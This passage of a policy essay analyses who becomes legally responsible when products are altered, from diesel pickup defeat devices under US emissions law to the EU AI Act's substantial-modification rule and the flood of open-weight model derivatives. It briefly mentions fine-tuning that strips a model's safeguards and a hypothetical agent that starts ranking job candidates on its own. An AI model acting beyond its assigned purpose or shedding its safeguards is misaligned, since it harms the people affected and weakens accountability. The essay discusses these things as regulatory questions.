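The newest route is the testing programme of the Specialty Equipment Market Association (SEMA), a trade group for companies that make and sell aftermarket parts. In a letter of 1 July 2026, EPA's current head of enforcement accepted that the programme's tests meet the 2020 policy's criteria (Hall, 2026). Manufacturers and sellers may "ordinarily rely" on a SEMA certificate, although EPA can still examine individual cases. SEMA News' *SEMA Certified-Emissions Program Earns EPA 'Reasonable Basis' Recognition* describes this as a route to sales in 49 states, because California still requires its own approval.

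| Route | Who judges the evidence before sale | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's own testing | The firm | No advance assurance from EPA |
| California exemption | CARB | Possible long wait |
| Federal certification | EPA | Light-duty vehicles and trucks only |
| SEMA certificate | SEMA | Not valid for sales in California |

If the firm adds an option that keeps the "check engine" light off when the catalytic converter is missing, none of these routes is likely to help.

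SEMA has a conflict of interest because it represents the industry whose parts it tests. European notified bodies also take fees from the firms they assess, but a state designates them. Hall's letter relies on SEMA's own description of the programme and doesn't require outside audits. EPA (2026) went further in its press release, calling SEMA an "alternative certification authority". A parts maker would be safer relying on the letter, which leaves EPA free to disagree with a certificate.

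People also dispute how long California's process takes. EPA's press release gives the wait as 12 to 18 months, while a spokesperson for the state gave an average of 90 days. The two sides may be measuring from different starting points. The release also described California's process as the only one that EPA recognised before July, but Arnold & Porter point out that EPA's own programme already existed and that the 2020 policy lists it.

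### Half a million diesel pickups

In *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), EPA's enforcement staff estimated that owners and workshops had removed the emissions controls from about 557,000 heavier diesel pickups between 2009 and 2019. They expected these trucks to emit about 570,000 extra tons of NOx and 5,400 extra tons of soot and other particles over their remaining lives.

The staff started from sales records they had gathered from 26 companies over about five years of investigations. They counted "delete tunes", which let an engine run without its emissions equipment and without setting off the warning light. They assumed that each tune sold meant one altered truck. The assumption is reasonable because an owner nearly always needs new software to remove the equipment, and suppliers usually lock each tune to one vehicle at a time.

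Some records came from distributors that sold only part of a product's total. The staff assumed that these records covered 25%, 50% or 75% of the product's sales, depending on how many other distributors offered it, and scaled them up to match. At 50%, 1,000 recorded sales would become 2,000. The staff counted 352,109 trucks from the records and extrapolated the other 205,369, or 37% of the total.

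The staff then calculated the pollution separately for each product line:

excess emissions = N × M × (Eₜ − Eᵤ)

N is the number of trucks, M is the distance each truck will still travel, and Eₜ and Eᵤ are the emissions per mile with and without tampering. A modern diesel pickup emits about 0.2 grams of NOx per mile. In EPA's tests, trucks without their emissions controls emitted about 8 to 10 grams per mile. If a tampered truck emits 9 grams per mile and has 100,000 miles left, the excess is 100,000 × 8.8 grams, or 880 kilograms. EPA's totals average slightly more, about 930 kilograms per truck.

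EPA estimated that the extra NOx was equivalent to the emissions of more than 9 million additional clean pickups. The number is so large because a clean truck emits very little NOx. The equivalent for particles would be much smaller, since they rose less in the tests.

The estimate probably misses a lot of tampering. It leaves out 12 product lines for which EPA had no sales data, all other types of vehicle, and trucks whose owners changed the software but kept the equipment. It could also overcount, because some buyers may never have installed their tunes and others may have bought a second one for the same truck. EPA kept the underlying records confidential, so outsiders can't check how much these errors matter.

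EPA also warned that it had no national estimate of tampering. It said the altered trucks made up about 15% of diesel pickups originally built with emissions controls, but this figure calls for similar caution because of how the staff calculated it. They divided the number of trucks altered over 11 years by the number of such pickups on the road in 2016, although some of the altered trucks had probably left the road by then and owners altered others later.

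### What suppliers paid

EPA made defeat devices a national enforcement priority from fiscal year 2020 to 2023. In that time it completed 172 civil cases with $55.5 million in penalties, an average of about $323,000 per case, according to EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*. It also completed 17 criminal cases, which resulted in $5.6 million in penalties, $1.2 million in restitution and a total of 54 months in prison.

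In a civil settlement announced in September 2024, the Texas company COBB Tuning agreed to pay $2,914,000 and to sell tuners and tunes only if CARB has approved them, according to EPA's *COBB Tuning Products, LLC Clean Air Act Settlement*. Since 2015 the company had made and sold more than 81,000 tuners, which are devices that reprogram a car's computer, and 8,400 exhaust pipes with missing or weaker catalysts.

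COBB also had to remove the delete features from its custom tuning software and, where possible, force updates onto customers' devices. It had to tell known customers that the products were illegal and stop providing technical support for them, and it could not sell the designs to anyone else. The forced updates are unusual because they reach products that customers have already bought, but an owner can keep the old software by keeping the device offline.

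The penalty was small for the number of products. EPA's *Advanced Flow Engineering, Inc., Clean Air Act Settlement* shows that Advanced Flow Engineering, a California maker of exhaust parts, paid even less per product. EPA reduced both companies' penalties because they couldn't afford more. EPA reported that its administrative judges imposed much higher penalties in two earlier cases, one of which the company lost by default.

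| Company | Products or violations | Penalty | Penalty for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| COBB Tuning | About 89,400 | $2,914,000 | $33 |
| Advanced Flow Engineering | At least 63,000 | $250,000 | $4 |
| Freedom Performance | 13,928 | $7,058,000 | $507 |
| Spartan Diesel | 5,000 | $4,100,000 | $820 |

A penalty of $4 or $33 is probably less than the profit on each part, so it would not by itself make the business unprofitable. The ban on future sales matters more. EPA expected the Advanced Flow settlement to stop about 12,000 illegal sales and prevent 830 tons of NOx emissions each year.

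### eBay and EZ Lynk

In 2023 the government also sued eBay over defeat devices that other people had listed on its site. A federal court in New York dismissed the case. According to *EPA Drops Suit Against eBay* (2025), by the law firm Sidley, the court held that eBay was not the seller of other people's products and had not caused the sales in the sense the Act requires. It also held that eBay was protected by section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which often shields websites from liability for what their users post. The government appealed but withdrew its appeal on 24 April 2025, so the dismissal stands.

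A company that sells its own hardware has a weaker claim to this protection. EZ Lynk sells a device and a phone app that let drivers install tunes written by others. The government sued it in 2021. A district court accepted the company's argument that it was only a platform, but the Second Circuit revived the case on 20 August 2025. According to Sidley's *Second Circuit Clarifies Scope of Communications Decency Act Immunity* (2025), the court found that the government had adequately alleged that EZ Lynk "directly and materially contributed" to the illegal software. At the time of the ruling, the government had not yet proved its allegations, which EZ Lynk disputes.

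The government then tried to identify the product's users by subpoenaing Apple, Google, Amazon and Walmart for data on at least 100,000 people who had downloaded the app or bought the device. In June 2026 a court refused to make Apple and Google hand over the data, according to Privacy Guides' *DOJ Stopped From Requiring Apple and Google to Hand Over the Data* (2026). The government may therefore struggle to trace the people who altered their vehicles even when it knows the supplier.

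### The retreat of 2026

Breaches of section 203(a)(3) carry civil penalties. To seek prison sentences, prosecutors had relied on a separate Clean Air Act crime, knowingly tampering with a required "monitoring device or method". They argued that a vehicle's diagnostic system was such a device. Because delete tunes also disable that system, the argument covered much of the trade.

On 21 January 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges over vehicle emissions defeat devices. It said it wanted to use resources efficiently and avoid "overcriminalization", and that it would still pursue civil cases "when appropriate" (Guillén, *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'*, 2026). By mid-February the department was dismissing more than a dozen prosecutions, and the decision may have affected 20 or more investigations (National Law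 Review, *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering*, 2026).

Some people and companies that courts had already punished also benefited. President Trump pardoned an imprisoned diesel tuner from Wyoming in November 2025, according to DieselNet's *US DOJ will no longer pursue criminal charges* (2026), and by early July 2026 he had pardoned others convicted of tampering with diagnostics. In March a court ended the probation of Rudy's Performance Parts, an aftermarket company, and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines. Sidley (2026), which defended the company, says the government did not oppose the request.

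On 29 June the president signed a memorandum titled *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix*. It requires EPA to publish guidance on what people may do to repair their own vehicles, act quickly on requests from organisations that can test aftermarket parts, and consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles to the original configuration.

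EPA responded on 1 July with a guidance letter on repairs and its letter accepting SEMA's programme. The guidance confirms that someone may take a vehicle out of its certified configuration during a repair if they restore that configuration before using the vehicle again. Arnold & Porter conclude that this adds little, because EPA had long accepted such repairs. The July letters don't change the stricter treatment of diagnostics, and EPA doesn't expressly promise in the guidance to leave individual owners alone.

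EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, was less guarded when he presented the memorandum, saying the agency would not be "going after people who are fixing their own vehicle", according to Aftermarket Intel's *Trump directs EPA to protect right to repair personal vehicles*. That promise doesn't obviously cover an owner who removes a working filter, because removing it is not a repair.

Both bans in section 203(a)(3) remain in force, and a later government could enforce them more strictly. It could also bring criminal charges for some of today's conduct, since prosecutors have five years to file them. The January policy doesn't protect people who commit other crimes along with tampering. In a Washington state case that also involves smuggling, prosecutors planned to seek a new indictment instead of dropping the case.

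State law continues to apply. According to EPA (2020), some states ban driving a tampered vehicle, and some ban selling or registering one. Several states have recently increased enforcement. States can find altered trucks at periodic inspections, which the federal government doesn't carry out. But according to The Drive's *EPA Finds Rolling Coal Is Making Pollution Worse in America*, many illegal parts can fool emissions systems well enough for a truck to pass.

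### Repair costs against dirty air

The first argument for the retreat is that prison is an unfairly severe punishment for changing a truck's software, especially when the charge depends on prosecutors' view that the diagnostic system is a "monitoring device". The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, was due to review one such conviction, but the government dropped the case first, so the court never settled the question.

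The other main argument is about repair costs. An owner with a broken exhaust system may face a large bill, and a small parts maker may wait months for approval of a cheaper part. The White House argues that more testing bodies would bring more lawful parts onto the market and lower prices. This is a good reason to add approval routes, but a weaker reason to stop prosecuting sellers of delete tunes, because those tunes don't repair anything.

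EPA's 2020 data also cast doubt on the idea that most tampering starts with an expensive breakdown. The staff estimated that about half of it took place by the time trucks were three years old, and over 85% by the time they were eight. Few exhaust systems should wear out within three years. Some owners of newer trucks probably wanted more power or better fuel economy, and others probably wanted to avoid the cost and time of maintaining the emissions controls. The ages are approximate because the staff calculated them from the average model year of the trucks that each tune fitted.

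The argument for prosecution is that fines may not deter companies that can't pay them. COBB and Advanced Flow both had their penalties reduced because they couldn't pay in full. A small workshop can close and reopen under another name, and its owner may fear prison more than a fine. But only 9% of cases under the national initiative were criminal, and the 54 months of prison average about three months per criminal case. The threat of prison may have had more effect than these figures suggest, but EPA's estimate stops in 2019, so it can't show whether tampering fell after that.

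Civil enforcement could restore some of the lost deterrence if EPA kept bringing cases. National Law Review notes that staff cuts at the Justice Department and fewer referrals from EPA may have reduced the number of civil court cases in 2025. If that decline continues, suppliers will have less to fear from both civil and criminal cases, even though their products remain illegal.

### Original makers and modifiers in Europe

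The EU also bans defeat devices, but its rules for cars mainly target the original manufacturer. Under Regulation (EC) No 715/2007, on emissions from cars and vans, a manufacturer may not use a defeat device unless an exception applies, such as when the engine needs one to protect against damage or an accident. In December 2020 the EU's Court of Justice read that exception narrowly, holding that a manufacturer can't justify a defeat device merely because it reduces wear or clogging in the engine.

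The case followed the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. Volkswagen had programmed millions of its own diesel cars to recognise an official test and pollute less during it. About half a million of these cars were in the United States, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Illegal Tampering by Diesel Pickup Owners Is Worsening Pollution*. EPA estimates a similar number of altered pickups, but according to The Drive, they emitted ten times as much extra NOx as the Volkswagens.

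The two problems also need different remedies. Regulators could make Volkswagen repair its cars or buy them back, because one company had written the software and knew which models contained it. Dozens of companies wrote the tunes for the pickups, and many workshops and owners installed them. Neither the truck makers nor EPA has a complete list of the altered trucks.

EU law covers these later modifiers in less detail. For lorries and buses, Regulation (EC) No 595/2009 forbids manufacturers, repairers and operators to tamper with systems that use a fluid such as AdBlue to clean the exhaust. For cars, much depends on national law. In Germany, for example, a car loses its operating permit if new engine software worsens its exhaust emissions, whoever wrote the software.

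The EU's newer emissions law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1257 (Euro 7), applies to new types of car and van from 29 November 2026. It requires manufacturers to protect their vehicles against tampering. A manufacturer may do this by locking the engine's software, which can also make it harder for an independent garage to repair the car.

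## How the EU AI Act adapts the product rule

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, moves the maker's duties to some of the people who alter an AI system, as machinery and software law do for their products. Emissions law, by contrast, mostly bans the alteration. The Act calls the responsible party the "provider", and most of the provider's duties concern high-risk systems. These are AI systems that are certain regulated products or safety components in them, and systems for listed uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Their providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documents, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment.

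The Act separates models from systems. A model is the trained network, and it becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The modifier rule in Article 25 covers only systems, and general-purpose models have their own, shorter chapter.

### Three ways to become the provider

Under Article 25(1), reproduced in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, an importer, a distributor, a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system in its work) or any other third party becomes the provider if it:

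- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The AI Act has much the same three triggers as EU medical-device law. Its Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification, and *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) traces the concept to the Commission's Blue Guide.

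| Element | Blue Guide | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Initial risk assessment | Initial conformity assessment |
| What changes | Performance, purpose or type | Anything in the system |
| Foresight | The manufacturer did not foresee the change | The provider did not foresee or plan the change |
| Effect | A different hazard or a higher risk | An effect on compliance with the high-risk requirements, or a new intended purpose |
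| Further supply | Needed, unless the law also covers first use | Not needed |
| Original maker's help | Not part of the test | Required, with an exception |

The AI Act's test is broader. A change of purpose is enough to meet it, even if the change adds no risk. The requirements also cover more than physical hazards, so retraining that makes a hiring tool less accurate for older applicants could count. As with the Cyber Resilience Act, a literal reading could even include improvements.

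Article 25 has no own-use exemption, so a company that alters its own hiring tool can become its provider, just as a factory that alters its own press can become its manufacturer.

Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its staff reconfigure the system to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feed it attendance and performance data, and add a feature that analyses video recordings. If the original assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

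He finds smaller changes harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's settings page. Lowering the cut-off alters no code or training data, but it could still change which groups of people reach an interview.

### What the original provider still owes

When the role passes to a modifier, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system. However, it must cooperate closely with the new one. Since the Act's amendment in July 2026, Article 25(2) has listed what this includes where relevant:

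- technical documents sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and the ways the system can fail
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

Someone who rebuilds an old press has no such right to the manufacturer's file, and the FDA only encourages device makers to publish what repairers need. Before the amendment, Schnurr asked for clarity on which documents a modifier could expect and what kind of access they would have. The new list partly clarifies this, although the original provider can still invoke trade secrets.

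The original provider does not have to cooperate or hand over documents if it has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". That wording fits a general chatbot better than a hiring tool that was high-risk from the start, so the exception probably matters most for changes of purpose. The exception is also badly drafted. Read literally, it sets aside all of Article 25(2), including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. But the rest of the exception refers only to cooperation and documents, which suggests that lawmakers meant to remove just those duties.

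Article 25(4) separately requires suppliers of AI models and components to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the help that provider needs. Schnurr points out that this paragraph has no exception for suppliers that prohibit high-risk uses. It exempts free and open-source components, unless they are general-purpose models. The developer of an open-weight general-purpose model may therefore need written agreements with companies it has never heard of. Schnurr also finds no direct duty on modifiers to tell the original provider what they have changed.

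### Dates after the July 2026 amendment

The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Article 25. According to EUR-Lex, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The amendment did not change the definition in Article 3(23).

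One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which are supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into something a company can test. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then. A modifier checking whether a change affects compliance therefore has little to test it against.

Older systems get a grace period. A provider that lawfully supplies one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep supplying the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. For presses and kettles, by contrast, each unit is judged by its own supply date. A "significant change" to the design ends the grace period, but the amendment does not specify whether this means the same as a substantial modification.

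The amendment also takes AI in machinery out of most of the Act, including Article 25. The Commission must instead add equivalent safety requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Who becomes the manufacturer will presumably depend on the narrower machinery test. Suppose a factory retrains the camera system that stops a robot when a person approaches, and the system becomes worse at recognising people in dark clothing. This would probably be a substantial modification under Article 3(23) of the Act, because accuracy is one of the Act's requirements. It might not be one under the machinery regulation if the fix is better training data rather than a new guard.

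### A product with no assessed purpose

All these tests compare a change with something the maker assessed earlier. A hiring tool has an intended purpose and, once the duties apply, a conformity assessment. A general-purpose chatbot usually has neither, because its developer offers it for almost any task and the Act does not require a high-risk assessment of it. Schnurr concludes that the substantial-modification framework does not apply to such systems in the same way.

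A company can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the system's purpose, without making any technical change. For example, a company that builds a tool to rank CVs on top of a chatbot becomes a provider even if it only wrote instructions for the chatbot. It is less clear whether a company becomes one if it gives all its staff a general assistant and someone in the personnel department uses it to summarise CVs. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, take the stricter view that a personnel department becomes a provider as soon as it runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening, even if people check the results.

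The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, published in May 2026, would put more responsibility on developers. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses, those uses would count as part of its intended purpose, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes them. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration*.

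On that reading, a developer that advertises its chatbot for every use is already the provider of a high-risk system, and an employer that uses the chatbot for hiring has not changed its purpose. A developer that consistently excludes hiring avoids becoming the provider of a high-risk hiring system. If an employer ignores the exclusion, the developer also has no duty to help it, at least under Article 25(2). Developers therefore have two reasons to exclude high-risk uses.

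Article 25 is harder still to apply to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent with access to a company's files might start comparing job candidates as a step towards some broader goal. The article applies to a person who changed the system's purpose, and in this case there may be no such person.

### The more a developer foresees

Because only unforeseen changes count, the more kinds of change a developer foresees, the fewer modifiers take on a provider's duties. Suppose two vendors sell identical hiring tools. One assesses its tool only for shortlisting the top 10% of applicants, while the other assesses every setting from 5% to 50%. A retailer that sets the tool to shortlist 30% may become the provider of the first vendor's tool but not of the second's.

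Schnurr describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice because it determines who pays for later assessments. A vendor might assess many settings to attract customers, or very few so that customers bear the cost. Chassis makers have a similar choice when they write conditions for body builders.

This result makes sense if the second vendor tested the whole range of settings, because someone has then assessed the risk and remains responsible for it. It makes much less sense if the vendor only listed the settings. For systems that keep learning after the sale, Article 43(4) exempts only changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. Article 3(23) requires only that the provider foresaw or planned the change in its assessment, and does not specify how thoroughly the provider must have examined the consequences.

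The problem is worse for open-weight models, because their developers know that people will fine-tune them, in some cases to remove safeguards. If this knowledge counted as foresight, almost no modifier would become responsible. The Act's reference to the conformity assessment suggests a stricter reading, in which only changes the developer assessed count as foreseen. But a general-purpose model has no such assessment. In American liability law, by contrast, Hobart had a duty to warn customers because it knew they removed the guards from its grinders.

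Even a properly planned change to one AI system can cause problems in another. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, as its assessment allowed, and it becomes more accurate for the elderly. The alarm system, which another vendor tested with the old scores, may now miss patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has substantially modified either system.

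Many small updates can also add up to a substantial change. Schnurr suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider checking for this periodically. The FDA gets a similar result by always comparing a repaired device with the version its maker originally sold.

### A threshold for general-purpose models

General-purpose models lack a baseline for comparing risks, so the Commission's July 2025 guidelines measure the modifier's effort instead. The guidelines are non-binding, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes. A modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train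 the original. For someone who retrains all the weights of a model trained on 15 trillion words, that threshold is roughly another 5 trillion words. The new provider's duties are limited to the modification, so it might, for example, add a description of its changes and new training data to the existing documents.

A company that modifies a model only for internal use may have even fewer duties. Under Recital 97, the duties for model providers don't apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights are unaffected. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Schnurr notes that a model used in a back office can gradually become essential to a service for customers, which would end the exemption.

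### Compute plus consequences

Hacker and Holweg accept the draft version of the threshold as a clear rule but consider it insufficient, because training on a small amount of data can change a model's behaviour in unexpected and harmful ways, and some changes, such as new standing instructions, involve no training. They also reject testing every fine-tuned model thoroughly, because small firms could not afford it.

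Their own test has two parts, and either can make the modifier a provider. The first is the one-third threshold, and the second is a "consequence scan", a structured review of how the change could harm the people it affects. The scan draws on failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank possible failures by how severe, likely and detectable they are.

| Change | Result under their test | Reason |
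|---|---|---|
| Letting a model search an ordinary company archive | Not a new provider | No significant new risk |
| Letting it search outdated maintenance manuals | Not a new provider | The fault is in the system around the model, and liability law covers injured workers |
| Fine-tuning it on news reports of accusations against named people | New provider | It may make false accusations |
| Altering its weights to remove safeguards | New provider | The danger rises sharply even if the change takes little computing power |

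The scan would catch the obvious cases that a compute threshold misses. It is less suited to catching the unexpected changes that Hacker and Holweg cite against relying on compute alone, because a modifier reviewing harmless-looking data may have no reason to predict them. The modifier also carries out the scan and has an interest in finding no major risk.

The legal basis is also uncertain, because Article 25 mentions high-risk systems but not models. Hacker and Holweg apply it to models by analogy, relying on Recital 109, which limits a provider's duties after fine-tuning to the fine-tuning itself. Their best argument uses the example of a company that trains another developer's powerful model on hate speech. If only the original developer could be a provider, nobody would have to assess the resulting chatbot, because the developer didn't make the change and the chatbot isn't a high-risk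 system. They accept that only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

They also want every "new provider" under the AI Act to count as a "new manufacturer" under the Product Liability Directive, provided the directive's other conditions are met. The directive takes its threshold from safety law, and they argue that the AI Act should supply it because it is the more specific law. A modifier would then face one test instead of two. This approach fits an ordinary consumer chatbot less well, because Article 3(23) refers to requirements that apply only to high-risk systems. The general test for consumer products may still apply to such a chatbot.

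### Testing the original and the altered model

Federated compliance, Hacker and Holweg's scheme for sharing the work, would partly create the missing baseline. The original developer tests its model on standard tasks and publishes the results. The modifier repeats those tests on the altered model, compares the results and adds tests for its own use of the model.

Suppose a chatbot built on a modified model decides who qualifies for car insurance and unfairly rejects some groups. If the original model does the same, its developer is responsible. If only the modified version does, the cause is probably the modifier's training data. If the modification made an existing bias worse, both the developer and the modifier may be liable.

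This works only if someone keeps the original model, so Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of unmodified models and a register of modified ones. If a developer did not deposit its model, courts would presume that a fault came from the original unless the developer proved otherwise. This presumption would require new legislation. Hacker and Holweg would also replace all-or-nothing provider status with two sets of duties. Substantial modifications would need a risk evaluation before release, and minor ones only an internal review and records. Small firms could use templates, but their liability would stay the same.

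Comparing the two models is a better way to find the cause of a fault than reviewing the training data alone, but it depends on choosing the right tests. Standard tasks may not include the one on which the altered model fails.

### Lists of examples and the missing guidelines

Schnurr's proposals are more modest and would need no new legislation. He wants the AI Office to publish criteria, a catalogue of where changes occur (the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the people who oversee it), and lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial. EU guidance on medical-device software already combines such examples with a flowchart. The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act offers a way to separate routine updates from risky ones, but covers only security.

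His main reason is that AI companies update their products constantly, and a broad definition could discourage improvements. Lists would help the engineers who make these decisions, but lists go out of date, and he warns against rigid criteria.

Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include companies as well as regulators and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to the series, although CERRE states that its members are not responsible for the content. His request for examples is reasonable whoever paid for the paper. His preference for leaving out routine updates deserves more scrutiny, because companies that sell or use AI would benefit from a narrow definition.

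The Commission is legally required to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but AI Act Service Desk's *Article 96* shows no deadline for them. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced that the Commission would write guidance on a range of practical issues during the year. The Commission appears not to have published the guidelines on substantial modification by early December, a year before Article 25 starts to apply.

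## What changes when the product is a file anyone can copy

Lawmakers wrote most rules on modifiers for things such as presses, scanners and vans, and they could take certain facts for granted:

- Altering a product costs enough that firms do most of the work.
- An inspector can trace each altered item.
- When people alter something for their own use, most of the harm stays with them.
- Someone can withdraw an unsafe item.
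- Experts can tell one modifier's work from another's.

All of these are less true of open-weight AI models, so rules that depend on them may fail even if the Commission publishes clear guidelines.

### How many altered models there are

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyses 1.86 million models there. Publishers can name the "parent" from which they made a model, and the paper uses these records to build family trees. In one tree, a language model from IBM has 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, 13 are quantised copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The other five are fine-tuned versions, and only two of them have descendants.

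Most chains of fine-tuned models are short, though some run to nearly 40 generations. The researchers counted 191,072 links between a model and a fine-tuned version of it, 40,922 chains of three models and 10,965 chains of four. Each fine-tuned model in this count has one parent, so about 21% had a recorded grandparent and about 6% a great-grandparent. Similarly, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that 7% of downloads go to models that have been through at least two rounds of changes.

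The site held over 300,000 models in August 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) retrieved 2,556,240 records on 3 February 2026. By July there were 2.9 million.

How many of these are derivatives depends on the definition. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, or over 200,000 if it included every model tagged "Qwen". Its August count, quoted by Constellation Research, was 151,448. Alibaba put the number above 300,000 that month, according to Fortune (2026).

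Based on the August figures, 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared every day. If an official spent one working day on each, this family alone would require more than 300 full-time officials.

### Shorter documents and looser licences

A model card is the page that describes what a model does and how to use it. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card was about twice as long as its derivative's, and that about 30% of derivatives had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card may refer readers to the parent's, but a template can't describe what the modifier changed or tested.

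Licences also changed in 15% of 320,065 recorded steps from parent to descendant, mostly from restrictive terms to permissive ones. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, forbids some uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the agreement. When descendants of Gemma changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms. The researchers suspect that the pressure to be open outweighs the fear of enforcement.

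Licence terms are lost even more often when someone builds a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 paths from a dataset through a model to an application. Licences written specially for AI models, which may ban uses such as surveillance, survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a model that writes program code, has such a licence, but of the 321 applications that use StarCoder and have a known licence, 314 dropped the model's licence. An application can lawfully have its own licence while the model inside keeps the original one, so a different licence on the application does not prove a breach. But someone who reads only the application's licence won't learn about the bans.

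Many publishers don't meet even the simplest licence conditions. Permissive licences typically require them to include the licence text and a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 4,077 models with such licences and found that 3.2% had both, compared with 74.2% of applications. This may be partly because software developers have long had tools that check licences automatically, but no comparable tools cover the whole path from dataset to application. If so, better tools might help more than stricter rules.

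### A €100 change and €20,000 of paperwork

Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as training the original model, according to 2023 research cited in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The cost can be trivial for a small model and a small set of examples.

Suppose the risk assessment, tests and documents for any modification cost €20,000. For a factory that spends €200,000 refitting a press, that adds 10% to the cost. For someone who fine-tunes a small model for €100, it is 200 times the cost of the work. Even a simplified check for €500 would cost five times as much as the fine-tuning.

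Copying partly offsets this. The refit serves one factory, but a fine-tuned model can be downloaded a million times, which brings the compliance cost down to €0.02 per copy. Few models are downloaded that often. Around half of those on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, and at 200 the cost would be €100 per copy, usually for something the publisher gives away. The 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads. Assessing all 200 would cost €4 million, while assessing a year's new Qwen derivatives would cost about €1.4 billion.

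These sums use the same amount of work for every change, but the amount probably varies. A quantised copy probably needs less testing than a medical chatbot, and automated tests could reduce the cost for both. Still, a modifier with no revenue has little reason to pay even a small fraction of €20,000. A factory in that position can choose a cheaper change that stays below the legal threshold, while a hobbyist can ignore the rule, publish under a false name or stop publishing.

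### Finding the parent but not the person

A car has a number plate and a press usually stays in one factory, but a published model may be identified only by the name of an online account. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites earlier research that found no documented parent for more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face. Some of these are original models with no parent, but many are derived from other models.

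A model's weights can help identify the model it came from, because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. The modelDNA tool takes samples from fixed positions in a model's tables of weights and compares them with samples from 37 well-known originals. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model of about 15 gigabytes, which takes around two minutes. In a test with 15 published models and eight possible parents, it found the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one, and it reported no false matches among the other 107 pairs.

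That is a small test, and the method has limits that more testing won't remove. It can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another model's answers without copying its weights. Hacker and Holweg would generally treat the result as a new model and its developer as a provider with full duties, so their rule would be strictest where the weights contain no evidence of origin. People can also disguise weights. The tool can identify a published file's parent model but not who altered it, and it can't find unpublished copies.

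### Harm outside the home

The own-use exemption for machinery makes sense because a badly altered bench saw mainly endangers the household that owns it. Someone who alters an AI model at home can use it to defraud strangers or make fake intimate images of them. Cheap fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes without the modifier intending it. Because a model can harm strangers, it is more like a diesel pickup, whose exhaust harms people far away. US emissions law has no own-use exemption.

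There is little direct evidence of how much harm altered models cause. Williams and colleagues describe verifiable examples as "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification led to a particular injury. They don't know whether altered image models produced some of the deepfakes reported in the press, but they think it plausible.

Most private changes, such as a company adapting a model to its own archive, are surely harmless. Ending the exemption would bring everyone who makes such changes under the law in order to reach the few who mean harm, and those few are the least likely to comply. An exemption based on the change itself, for example one that excluded the deliberate removal of safeguards, would fit the danger better than one based on who uses the model.

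### Removing a model from a website

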